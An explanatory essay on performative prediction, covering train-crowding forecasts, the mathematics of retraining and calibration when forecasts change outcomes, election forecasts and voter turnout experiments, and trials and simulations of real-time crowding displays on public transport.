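# When public-facing predictions change the behaviour they predict

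## How a prediction can change the thing it predicts

A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about because people or institutions act on it. A forecast that a train will be full is a simple example. Chiltern Railways, a British train operator, publishes such forecasts in its app and journey planner up to three weeks ahead. It bases them on each service's passenger counts from the previous two weeks, shows them as icons on a three-tier scale, and, as of August 2025, updates the counts every Friday morning. The company hopes passengers will use the icons to pick quieter trains. If enough of them do, the train marked busy leaves with empty seats, and the icon has affected the next passenger counts.

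A forecast of rain may empty a beach, but it does not change whether it rains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace this contrast between weather and economic forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it ruled out reliable economic forecasting. Forecasts of natural events can also affect what they predict, however. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, counts climate forecasts as performative because they shape policies that affect later weather. Whether a forecast can have this effect depends on whether the people who act on it can change the quantity it predicts.

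A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction is self-negating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely, as with the train. Both terms compare how likely the outcome is with and without the prediction. They don't imply that the prediction turns out right or wrong, and a self-negating forecast can be exactly correct, as the arithmetic below will show.

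### Who acts on the prediction

Sometimes the public reads a forecast and responds to it directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert, who all take the side road that a navigation app rates fastest and so jam it. Each driver's choice alters the outcome for the others.

In other cases, a professional acts on the prediction instead of the person it concerns. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge, and a high score can prompt a follow-up that prevents the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) discuss this case in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. The patient may never see the score. Its effect depends on whether a clinician acts on it and whether the follow-up works.

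An institution can also build the prediction into a rule for allocating money or help. Some school districts in the United States predict each student's chance of graduating and direct support to those with low chances, hoping to prove the predictions of failure wrong. Such rules often have a cutoff, so two students with nearly identical scores can receive quite different treatment, which complicates the theory below.

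People can also respond to a model without seeing its predictions. Loan applicants who know that a bank scores applicants on their open credit lines may close some before applying. This changes their data, but not necessarily their ability to repay.

### The 2020 framework

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave all of this a common mathematical form, and most later theory builds on it. Standard machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D that generates every data point z = (x, y), where x stands for the features of a case (a train's route and departure time, say) and y for its outcome. A model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures its error on one data point. Training means finding the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a distribution map D(θ), the function that gives the data the world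 produces once a given model is in use. The quantity of interest is then the performative risk, a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ now appears twice, a developer can reduce the risk either by fitting the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by deploying a model that shifts the data towards cases that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

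The framework has two notions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk among the models available:

θ_PO minimises PR(θ) over θ.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting a new model to those data, and seeing whether the new model does any better. This check cannot show whether the model is optimal, because data gathered under one model do not in general show how another would perform once people started acting on its predictions.

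A biased coin, adapted from the 2020 paper, shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Let a feature X be either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true chance of heads is 1/2 + (a + bθ)X, where a is the strength of the real signal and b is how strongly the forecast shifts the coin. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = a/(1 − b) and the optimal one has θ = a/(1 − 2b). Suppose a = b = 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts 75% heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model's average squared error is nevertheless lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

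### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining: they fit a model, deploy it, collect the data that follow, and fit again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

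Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below one, so the distance shrinks geometrically. This requires that a small change in the model shift the data so little that retraining moves the model by less than the original change. For such losses, stable and optimal models also lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data.

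Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model's forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast is stable.

Cutoffs like the one in that example are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the weak-influence restrictions "patently false in practice", pointing to doctors who treat every patient above a fixed risk. When a patient's score crosses that cutoff, their prospects change in a jump, which no finite ε can bound. More computing power can't be relied on to make up for a failed condition either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the convergence threshold, finding even an approximately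 stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists doubt can be done efficiently.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by relaxing the goal. The developer keeps a collection of models and draws one at random for use. They show that for convex losses, some mixture of this kind is always stable, however abruptly people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. Their procedure finds a stable mixture after a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In practice, a hospital might not agree to choose its risk model at random.

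### The crowded train in numbers

Let p be the load that an operator publishes for a train and y the load that results, with 1 meaning a full train. Suppose that

y = 1.2 − 0.5p.

When the published load rises by 0.1, enough passengers go elsewhere to lower the actual load by 0.05 of the train's capacity. The operator retrains crudely, by publishing the last load it measured. It first publishes a forecast of 0 and measures a load of 1.2. It then publishes 1.2 and measures 0.6, publishes 0.6 and measures 0.9, and publishes 0.9 and measures 0.75. Each error is half the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign, so the figures approach 0.8, where the published and actual loads agree. At that point the forecast is exactly right, but publishing it keeps the load well below the 1.2 that would follow from a forecast of 0.

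Now let passengers react three times as strongly:

y = 2.0 − 1.5p.

The balance point is again 0.8, since 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. An operator that published 0.8 would be right every day. One that starts slightly off, at 0.9, measures 0.65, then 1.025, 0.46, 1.31 and 0.04. Each error is 1.5 times the last. In practice the swings would stop growing once the train was empty or packed, because the response is no longer linear there, but they would continue.

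With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the theorem's condition reduces to a sensitivity below 1. The mild passengers meet this condition with a sensitivity of 0.5, but the strong ones have a sensitivity of 1.5. A correct forecast exists in both cases, but naive retraining can reach it only for the mild passengers.

An operator can reduce the swings, for example by predicting the average of the last two loads instead of repeating the latest one. In this example, that is enough to bring even the strong case to 0.8. Chiltern's two-week window also tends to reduce the swings, though any delay in publishing new counts works against this.

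*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies another remedy, regularisation, which adds a penalty on large predictions to the training objective. In this linear setting, a penalty of weight δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, and retraining converges whenever the feedback coefficient (here −1.5) is smaller in magnitude than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the strong case settles, but at a published load of 0.57, half the actual load of 1.14. This error would be harmless for ranking videos, one of Hardt's examples, because shrinking every score by the same factor keeps their order, but a passenger who wants a seat needs an accurate load forecast.

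Hardt also shows how to recover the feedback coefficient. After the initial forecast of 0.9, the loads were 0.65 and then 1.025, so the published figure changed by −0.25 and then by +0.375. Dividing the second change by the first gives the coefficient, −1.5. With it, the operator can solve for 0.8 directly and skip the remaining rounds. This works only if nothing else about the train changed in the meantime.

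### Drift with other causes

When a model's errors grow, the cause is usually something other than its own predictions. A new timetable or a school holiday changes the number of passengers on a train regardless of what the operator publishes, and an ageing population changes a hospital's patients regardless of what its models predict. Machine-learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for any change over time in the process that generates the data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous drift, which comes from outside, from endogenous drift, which a model's own use causes. Both appear on a monitoring dashboard as larger errors, and the usual response to both is to retrain the model. Retraining itself sets off the next shift only when the drift is endogenous.

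The 2020 framework leaves outside causes out: deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them back by mixing two sources,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that changes over time for its own reasons and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share of the data in period t. The condition for retraining becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), with α the smallest share that the outside source ever has. A larger outside share therefore makes retraining more tolerant of strong feedback. If half the data in the crowding example came from a source that ignored the forecast, the coefficient of −1.5 would fall to −0.75 and the swings would die down. The price is that the stable model itself now moves as P_t changes. Retraining on the latest data follows it well when the outside world changes slowly and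 badly when it lurches.

### Calibration and AUC

Evaluators usually judge a model that outputs probabilities on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the event happens in 30% of the cases given a 30% chance. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases, and its standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). In a breast-cancer study, *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

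A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give probabilities too inaccurate to use. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a model that gives a high-risk patient a 7% chance of an event and a low-risk patient a 1% chance, when the true figures are 70% and 10%.

Calibration and squared error are both harder to interpret when predictions affect outcomes. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, however they affect the outcomes, provided that they don't change the features and the forecaster may randomise. But he also showed that calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose the probability of an event always equals its forecast, so that it happens half the time when the forecaster announces 50% and always when the forecaster announces 100%. Announcing 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated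 but has a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible for a calibrated forecast. Announcing 100% for everyone is just as well calibrated and has no error, so a forecaster cannot use calibration to choose between the two.

The AUC can also mislead when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a school district's model correctly estimates that some students have a 40% untreated risk of dropping out and others have a 10% risk. Untreated risk is the chance of the outcome if nobody acts on the prediction. The district tutors the 40% group, and its dropout rate falls to 10%. Both groups now have the same dropout rate, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and the 40% forecasts look badly calibrated, even though the model ranked the students correctly and the tutoring worked. Conversely, if a bank's interest rates pushed its riskiest borrowers into default, the AUC would improve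 because of the harm.

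## Election forecasts and whether a published forecast can come true

In the crowded-train example, a published load of 0.8 turned out exactly right. Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis gave economists little hope of finding such a figure. He argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and therefore the outcome. Suppose an institute forecasts a wheat shortage and a price of 120. Farmers who believe it plant more wheat, and the price comes out at 90. If the institute foresees this and publishes 90 instead, farmers plant less and the price ends up above 90. Every correction causes a reaction that makes it wrong. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes this endless regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

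In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case in an essay called "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, whereas in current usage the prediction only has to make the outcome more likely. He also saw that the error is hard to expose because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. His institutional remedy was deposit insurance, which removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear such a rumour.

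### Simon's curve

Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by the social scientist Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, both papers concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the published figure.

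In Simon's case, some voters may switch to the candidate who is ahead in the forecast (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect). A curve on a square graph can show the result that each possible forecast would lead to, with candidate A's published vote share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right, because the two shares are equal there.

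Let R(p) be A's actual share of the vote when the published forecast is p. The actual share can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be exactly 0 for some p. At that point the curve meets the diagonal, and the published forecast matches the result.

Suppose 58% would vote for A if nobody published a forecast, and that because of an underdog effect A loses 0.6 points for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If the pollster publishes 58%, A gets 53.2%, but a forecast of 55% would come true. If there is instead a bandwagon effect, and A gains 0.2 points for every point above 50%, the forecast that would come true is 60%. In both cases, a pollster who wants to be right has to publish a figure other than the 58% the polls found.

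The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 proof depended on the forecaster's successive corrections converging. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it, and the crowded train example shows why. When passengers reacted strongly, each new forecast was further from the truth than the last, yet a forecast of 0.8 would still have been correct, and a forecaster who knew the curve could have found it from the crossing without making any corrections.

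Election forecasters don't know the curve, because they can't publish several figures for the same election and compare the results. The curve may also cross the diagonal more than once. A strong bandwagon effect can bend it into an S that meets the diagonal at, say, 40%, 50% and 60%. A published forecast of either 40% or 60% for A would then come true, and the choice between them would decide whether A loses or wins.

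Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow objected, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, that the theorem behind Simon's proof doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about the theorem, but this matters little in an electorate of millions. If raising the published figure by a tenth of a point never moves the result by more than a tenth, some published figure will be within a tenth of a point of the result. Discontinuity is a more serious problem when many voters react at the same threshold. Suppose A's supporters relax once a forecast puts A above 50%. If A gets 55% of the vote after any published figure up to 50% and 45% after any higher one, no published figure can come true.

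*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the more basic objection that Simon's proof rests mainly on sociology rather than mathematics. That seems fair, because whether the curve has a break in it depends on how voters behave, which no theorem can establish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg was still fairly optimistic three decades after the original paper, arguing in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-negating cases.

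### Do forecasts keep voters at home?

How far forecasts move real voters is a separate matter, and much of the experimental work concerns turnout. In a standard model from political science, a person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of having voted and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers P.

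Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, suspected that forecasts affect voters' behaviour more when they give a candidate's probability of winning instead of an expected vote share. The same polls yield numbers that look very different in the two formats. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate with an expected vote share of 52% and a standard error of two points, who has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

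Westwood and colleagues first showed 4,151 members of a national survey panel a hypothetical Senate race in which candidate A shared their views. Some saw A's expected vote share, some the equivalent probability of winning, and some both. When A was well ahead, the average answers were:

| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| A will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
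| A has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Some had apparently confused the probability with the vote share, since 8.6% of those who saw only a probability gave a vote share within one point of it.

About 93% of these people said they would vote whatever they had seen, so their answers revealed little. In their second experiment, Westwood and colleagues therefore charged people to vote. They recruited 1,171 people for an online game of five rounds and randomly assigned them to teams. Each player started with $15, could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a randomly drawn vote share and probability of winning. Moving the probability 20 points away from 50% cut voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it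 40 points cut voting by 6.9 percentage points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect.

I would not lean on that last result, a cautious reader might say, and the numbers bear this out.

The estimated coefficients were similar, −0.17 for probability and −0.13 for vote share, but the vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60% and their coefficient was far less certain (p = 0.48). A typical swing in probability had a larger effect than a typical swing in vote share. The game is good evidence that lopsided probabilities discouraged voting, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that lopsided vote shares did not.

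The players did not follow the standard model closely. A deciding vote turned a $2 loss into a $2 win, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the chance of casting that vote exceeded one in four. The chance is that high only when the election odds are very close to even, yet many people voted when the odds were well outside that range. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling players that their group had about 32 members rather than about 512 made no detectable difference. Players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

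Lower turnout can make a forecast self-negating only if the candidates lose different proportions of their voters, because equal proportional losses leave their vote shares unchanged. If 52 of every 100 likely voters favour candidate A, and 7% of A's supporters stay at home while everyone else votes, A's share drops to 50.2%. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on favoured and unfavoured teams reacted differently.

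Westwood and colleagues suggest that something like this may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, when forecasts gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. The audience for forecasting sites leaned left, and in their survey, probability forecasts raised people's certainty about the result most when their own candidate was ahead. The harm to Clinton remains a conjecture. In US election surveys, people who expected one candidate to win comfortably were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may have differed from other people in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

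Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the survey shows people to be underconfident. On one measure he is right, since respondents who saw an 87% chance of winning put it at about 70%. Pew Research Center also notes in its summary that the study doesn't show voters overestimating a candidate's chance of winning. But respondents who saw the equivalent vote share put the chance even lower, at about 60%, and the turnout argument depends only on probabilities making a race look more settled than vote shares do. The probabilities also gave respondents a more accurate idea of who would win, which is a problem for anyone who wants to drop them.

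Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same effect on beliefs. Participants who saw Clinton's chance of winning estimated her vote share at 60.5%, when the forecast was 52.6%. Across four studies with 854 people, however, they found no significant effect on intentions to vote (p = 0.13). One of the turnout study's authors replied that such questions can't detect an effect when almost everyone says they will vote. Urminsky pointed out that win probabilities and vote-share forecasts give similar impressions when a race is close, while in a lopsided race very many people would have to abstain to change the winner. Gelman read both papers and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

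Experiments disagree on the direction of the effect. In the laboratory elections of *What makes voters turn out*, subjects voted more often the more likely they thought their side was to win, which would make a forecast self-fulfilling. A bandwagon effect would do the same. *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* (Gill, 2020) reports one from a study of thousands of French elections, in which some voters backed the expected winner and often swayed the result.

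The largest turnout effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast made weeks earlier. In field experiments, phone calls reporting a close race raised turnout among the people they reached. Postcards had no detectable effect, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had read them. None of this work shows that a probabilistic forecast lowered turnout in a real election.

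A clearer case of a forecast moving a market came on election night in 2018. Partial counts skewed FiveThirtyEight's live model, which briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The odds of this on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by two to four basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Little else happening at the time could explain the jump.

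### Calibrated forecasts for any response

Simon's proof doesn't cover a curve with a break in it, and it gives no method for finding the crossing. Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts can always be found addresses both gaps, because it allows for any response to the forecast, jumps included. For an election, the features x might be a district's past results, p the published chance that party A wins there, and y either 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The forecaster uses a randomised rule f, which draws p from a distribution that depends on x. The rule is performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, on a collection C of checks if

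|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where the average is over the outcomes that follow from publishing p. Each check c gives weight to some cases and not to others. A check that always equals 1 compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the agreement that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani wanted. One that equals 1 only in rural districts compares forecasts with outcomes there. Checks can also depend on p, for example by giving most weight to forecasts near 70%.

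To find such a rule, Perdomo turns to a problem that looks harder. In online calibration, a forecaster plays repeated rounds against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks any outcome. Researchers already had methods that keep the total error on every check growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average error shrinks towards zero. A public that reacts to forecasts is no worse than this opponent. The forecaster can therefore run an online method for n rounds on real cases, keep the n rules it produced, and pick one of them at random for each new case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every check is then at most

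Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) is the online method's limit on its total error and |C| is the number of checks. For good methods Regret(n) grows like √n, so four times as many cases halve this limit.

One such method, called K29, computes a score for each figure the forecaster might publish next. The score adds up past errors (outcome minus forecast, y − p), with more weight on similar cases that had similar forecasts. A positive score means that outcomes in comparable cases were above the forecasts. If the score is positive at 1, the forecaster publishes 1; if it is negative at 0, the forecaster publishes 0. Otherwise the score crosses zero at some figure in between, and the forecaster publishes that figure. This is Simon's pencil argument applied to the forecaster's own score, which must be continuous, so the method works even if voters respond abruptly to the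 forecast.

Randomising can make forecasts right on average despite the break in the voters' response. In the earlier example, voters give A 55% after any published share up to 50% and 45% after any higher one. A forecaster who tosses a coin between publishing 50% and 50.1% gets an average result of 50%, almost exactly the average forecast, but each individual forecast is still wrong by about five points. The rule passes the checks because they vary continuously with p, so 50% and 50.1% count as nearly the same forecast. Looking at the two figures separately would reveal the errors. Being right on average over many coin tosses is of little use for a presidential election, which happens once every four years.

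### When calibration picks the worst forecast

When an event's probability always equals the published figure, as in the earlier example, calibration can't separate good forecasts from bad ones. In another of Perdomo's examples, a forecaster can be calibrated only by being inaccurate. The event's probability is one percentage point above the published figure when that figure is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 0% sees the event 1% of the time and has a squared error of 0.01. Publishing 100% gives the same error, but both forecasts are miscalibrated by a point. A calibrated forecaster has to mix 50% with a figure just above it, which raises the squared error to about 0.25, roughly the highest possible here. Retraining would not reveal the problem. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster who passes suitable checks is performatively stable, so on data produced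 by forecasts near 50%, forecasting anything else looks worse.

Readers can take a calibrated forecast's published probability at face value, but they can't infer from it how uncertain the event would have been without the forecast. If the event's probability simply follows the forecast, an election may have 50-50 odds only because the forecaster published those odds.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must both match outcomes and steer them, but leaves open what other goals it should serve. Squared error would be a poor goal for elections. If the winner depended on the published figure, a forecaster could get a perfect score by publishing 100% for A, which would make A win, or 0%, which would make the opponent win.

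## Crowding information on trains and buses

The effect of a published prediction on behaviour should be easier to measure for train crowding than for elections, because a metro operator sees a new result every few minutes, on trains that run the same route all day, while an election forecaster sees one every few years. Few people have tried to measure it, though, and when Drabicki, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Modelling the effects of real-time crowding information in urban public transport systems*, they knew of probably only one study of how real passengers responded to such information. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys and simulations.

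### Measuring a load and showing it

Many trains measure their own weight, mainly to help with braking. Transport for London used these measurements in a 2017 trial at Shoreditch High Street station, where a screen showed in green, amber or red how full each part of the next train was, according to City Monitor. Operators estimate the number of passengers by subtracting the weight of the empty car and dividing the rest by the weight of an average passenger (78 kg with luggage, in one Stockholm calculation). Other vehicles have automatic passenger counters. Smart-card records show when people entered a station, but the operator has to work out which train they caught. The trip-planning app Transit also asks riders how crowded their bus is, according to its *Check Your Trip's Crowding Level*.

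Passengers usually see a few broad levels instead of a number. STO, the bus agency in Gatineau, Quebec, labels a bus "not crowded" if passengers occupy less than half the seats and "some crowding" if they occupy more. STO's *Space availability on buses* points out that riders can wait if the next bus is full and the following one has room.

Most of these displays report a measurement of how full the train was when it left the last station. People on the platform want to know how full a car will be after they board, so they use the reading as a forecast. Their decisions about boarding can then change how full the train is when it leaves.

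Passengers also get off in the meantime. *Predicting passenger loading level on a train car* (2018) describes a system that accounts for this by counting the people in each car and using past passenger flows to estimate how many will leave at the next station. It then shows waiting passengers the expected load after those people have left.

Crowding forecasts made further ahead are less reliable. In research on the Stockholm metro that Drabicki and colleagues review, forecasts based only on past loads were correct up to about 60% of the time. Adding same-day measurements raised this to as much as 80%, and to over 90% in the last few minutes before departure. Accuracy measured on trains without displays may be lower once passengers act on the forecasts.

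### The Stockholm platform trial

On six weekday afternoons in May 2015, researchers tested a crowding display at Tekniska Högskolan, a Stockholm metro station next to a university campus. Most passengers enter the southbound platform at its south end, near where the first of the train's three cars stops. An observer at the previous station, a little over two minutes away, judged how full each car was and radioed the result ahead. A screen then showed each car in green (under 150 passengers), orange (150 to 250) or red (over 250). A loudspeaker gave the same information for part of each afternoon.

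The researchers compared 57 trains from the trial with 72 from the same days a year earlier. Across all trains, the display had no detectable effect. The first car took 55.3% of boarding passengers in 2014 and 54.7% during the trial. An effect appeared only on crowded trains, those arriving with more than the median load of 270 passengers. On these, the first car's share of boarding passengers fell by 4.3 percentage points (p = 0.06) and the second car's rose by 4.1 (p = 0.03), so the display's reading was mildly self-negating. On emptier trains the first car's share rose by 2.8 points. This could be chance, but passengers who see a green first car do know that they needn't walk further.

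This evidence is weak. The result for crowded trains depends on splitting the sample at the median, and an analysis that used the exact load instead found no significant effect. A comparison with a week shortly before the trial also found no significant effect, although it included only 28 trains and its estimate was in the same direction. The researchers switched the loudspeaker on and off during the trial but not the screen. Turning the screen on only on alternate days would have separated its effect from that of other changes between 2014 and 2015.

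Passengers in the trial may also have had little reason to move. First cars arrived with an average of 115 people, well below the threshold for orange, so an accurate screen may often have shown three green cars. It would never have shown red, because no arriving car in the data reached 250.

More passengers liked the display than acted on it. Video of about 3,000 people showed that 31% noticed the screen. Of 118 passengers interviewed, 97% understood it and 85% found it useful or very useful. Multiplying these figures gives about 25% who noticed, understood and valued the information, roughly six times the share who changed cars on crowded trains. Many of those who didn't change cars probably valued a shorter walk at their destination more than extra space.

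### What riders say and what they choose

Passengers can change cars with a short walk, but to avoid a whole train they have to wait several minutes. In surveys, many people say they would wait. Drabicki and colleagues cite a Paris study in which 13% would let a slightly crowded train go, and 75% would do so if the first train was full and the second had seats. In Calgary, 45% of commuters and 65% of other passengers said they would skip a crowded light-rail train.

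Preston, Pritchard and Waterson note that fewer passengers than might be expected choose a different train to avoid standing. They suggest this is because passengers have appointments to keep or face long gaps between trains, and because operators rarely tell them how crowded the alternatives are. If missing information is the main obstacle, displays could bring behaviour closer to the survey answers. The Stockholm trial can't show whether they would, because it recorded which car people boarded, not who waited for a later train.

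Researchers often express passengers' dislike of crowding as a time multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that ten minutes in a crowded vehicle feel as bad as fifteen in an uncrowded one. According to Drabicki and colleagues, average multipliers for the fullest vehicles reach 2.1 to 2.5 in some surveys, but are 1.55 to 1.95 in studies of actual behaviour. People seem to tolerate more crowding than they say they do.

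Kapatsila, Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of crowding level information provision on the revealed route choice*, studied real choices by users of the Transit app in Metro Vancouver. Users were less likely to choose a route the more crowded it was. For rapid transit, such as light rail, the crowding multiplier was 2.23 when the vehicle was at or above 100% occupancy, so a ten-minute ride counted as about 22 uncrowded minutes. Users treated a crowded trip on a regular bus as almost six minutes longer than it was. Kapatsila and colleagues consider their estimates comparable to those from smart-card data, although 2.23 is above the range the earlier review gives for actual behaviour.

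The study is quasi-experimental, meaning it uses differences that arose without random assignment. Its statistical model accounts for repeated choices by the same person. But crowded routes differ from quiet ones in other ways, and regular riders may avoid a line because they already know it is packed. *The Use of Behavioural Insights for Crowding Management on Public Transit* (Kapatsila, 2024) treats the app data as confirmation that crowding information influences route choice. That is plausible, but the multiplier alone doesn't show how many riders would have chosen differently if the app had hidden the crowding level.

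App users may also differ from other passengers. A commuter who takes the same bus every morning has little reason to open a trip planner, so their choices are likely to be missing from the data. Kapatsila and colleagues checked that their data represented travel behaviour in the region, but people who don't use the app could still respond differently to a platform screen. Even a good estimate of individual choices doesn't show whether the vehicles became less crowded, because that also depends on what the other passengers did.

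### Simulating a whole network

Simulations can track every passenger at once. In the three simulations below, each passenger weighs walking, waiting and riding time, and counts a crowded minute as more than a minute. The results depend on how many passengers the modellers assume will respond to crowding information.

For Kraków, Drabicki and colleagues assumed that all of them would. Passengers saw a crowding level for each stretch of a line, taken from the last vehicle to have covered it. In their model of a typical afternoon peak, this information improved the overall travel experience by 3% and cut the worst effects, such as being unable to board, by 30%. The model also measures accuracy by comparing the crowding level passengers saw with the level they found on board. Drabicki and colleagues worry most about underestimates, because passengers who expect space and find none may stop trusting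 the display. An overestimate may just mean that passengers heeded the warning and went elsewhere.

A simulation of Warsaw's bus line 523 modelled bunching. A late bus has more people to pick up at each stop, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the half-empty bus behind it catches up. Passengers in the model saw how full the next two buses were. They decided whether to wait using a rule from a survey, *Should I stay or should I board?*, and at the busiest stops 30% to 70% of them let a full bus go.

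When every passenger used the information, perceived journey time fell by about 5% and time spent in the most crowded conditions fell by 40%. Perceived journey time fell by 2% when a quarter of passengers used it and by 4% to 5% when half or three-quarters did, but the buses stayed badly bunched until at least three-quarters used it. If real passengers are less patient than survey respondents, as the evidence on waiting suggests, the benefits would be smaller at every level of use.

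*Modeling the effect of real-time crowding information (RTCI) on passenger distribution* (Peftitsi, Jenelius and Cats, 2022) simulated the whole Stockholm metro in the morning rush, with separate crowding information for each car. When all passengers responded to the information in an app, perceived riding time fell by 0.7%, but people walked more to reach emptier cars. The total benefit was largest when half the passengers responded. Similarly, installing platform screens only at the ten busy stations with the most uneven boarding saved twice as much as installing them everywhere.

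The benefit also depended on demand, peaking at 120% of current passenger numbers. Beyond that, it shrank because every car was so full that passengers gained little by moving to another.

### When everyone follows the last train

More crowding information can do less good because everyone may respond to the same outdated reading. In the Stockholm simulation, the display for the next train shows the previous train's loads and doesn't account for how passengers will react.

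Suppose 100 people board each two-car train at a terminus, and by habit 70 of them choose the front car. A screen now shows which car was emptier on the previous train. Some passengers go to that car, and the rest split 70 to 30 as before.

| Share who follow the screen | People in the front car on successive trains |
|---|---|
| None | 70, 70, 70, 70 |
| 25% | about 53 each time |
| 50% | 35, 85, 35, 85 |
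| All | 0, 100, 0, 100 |

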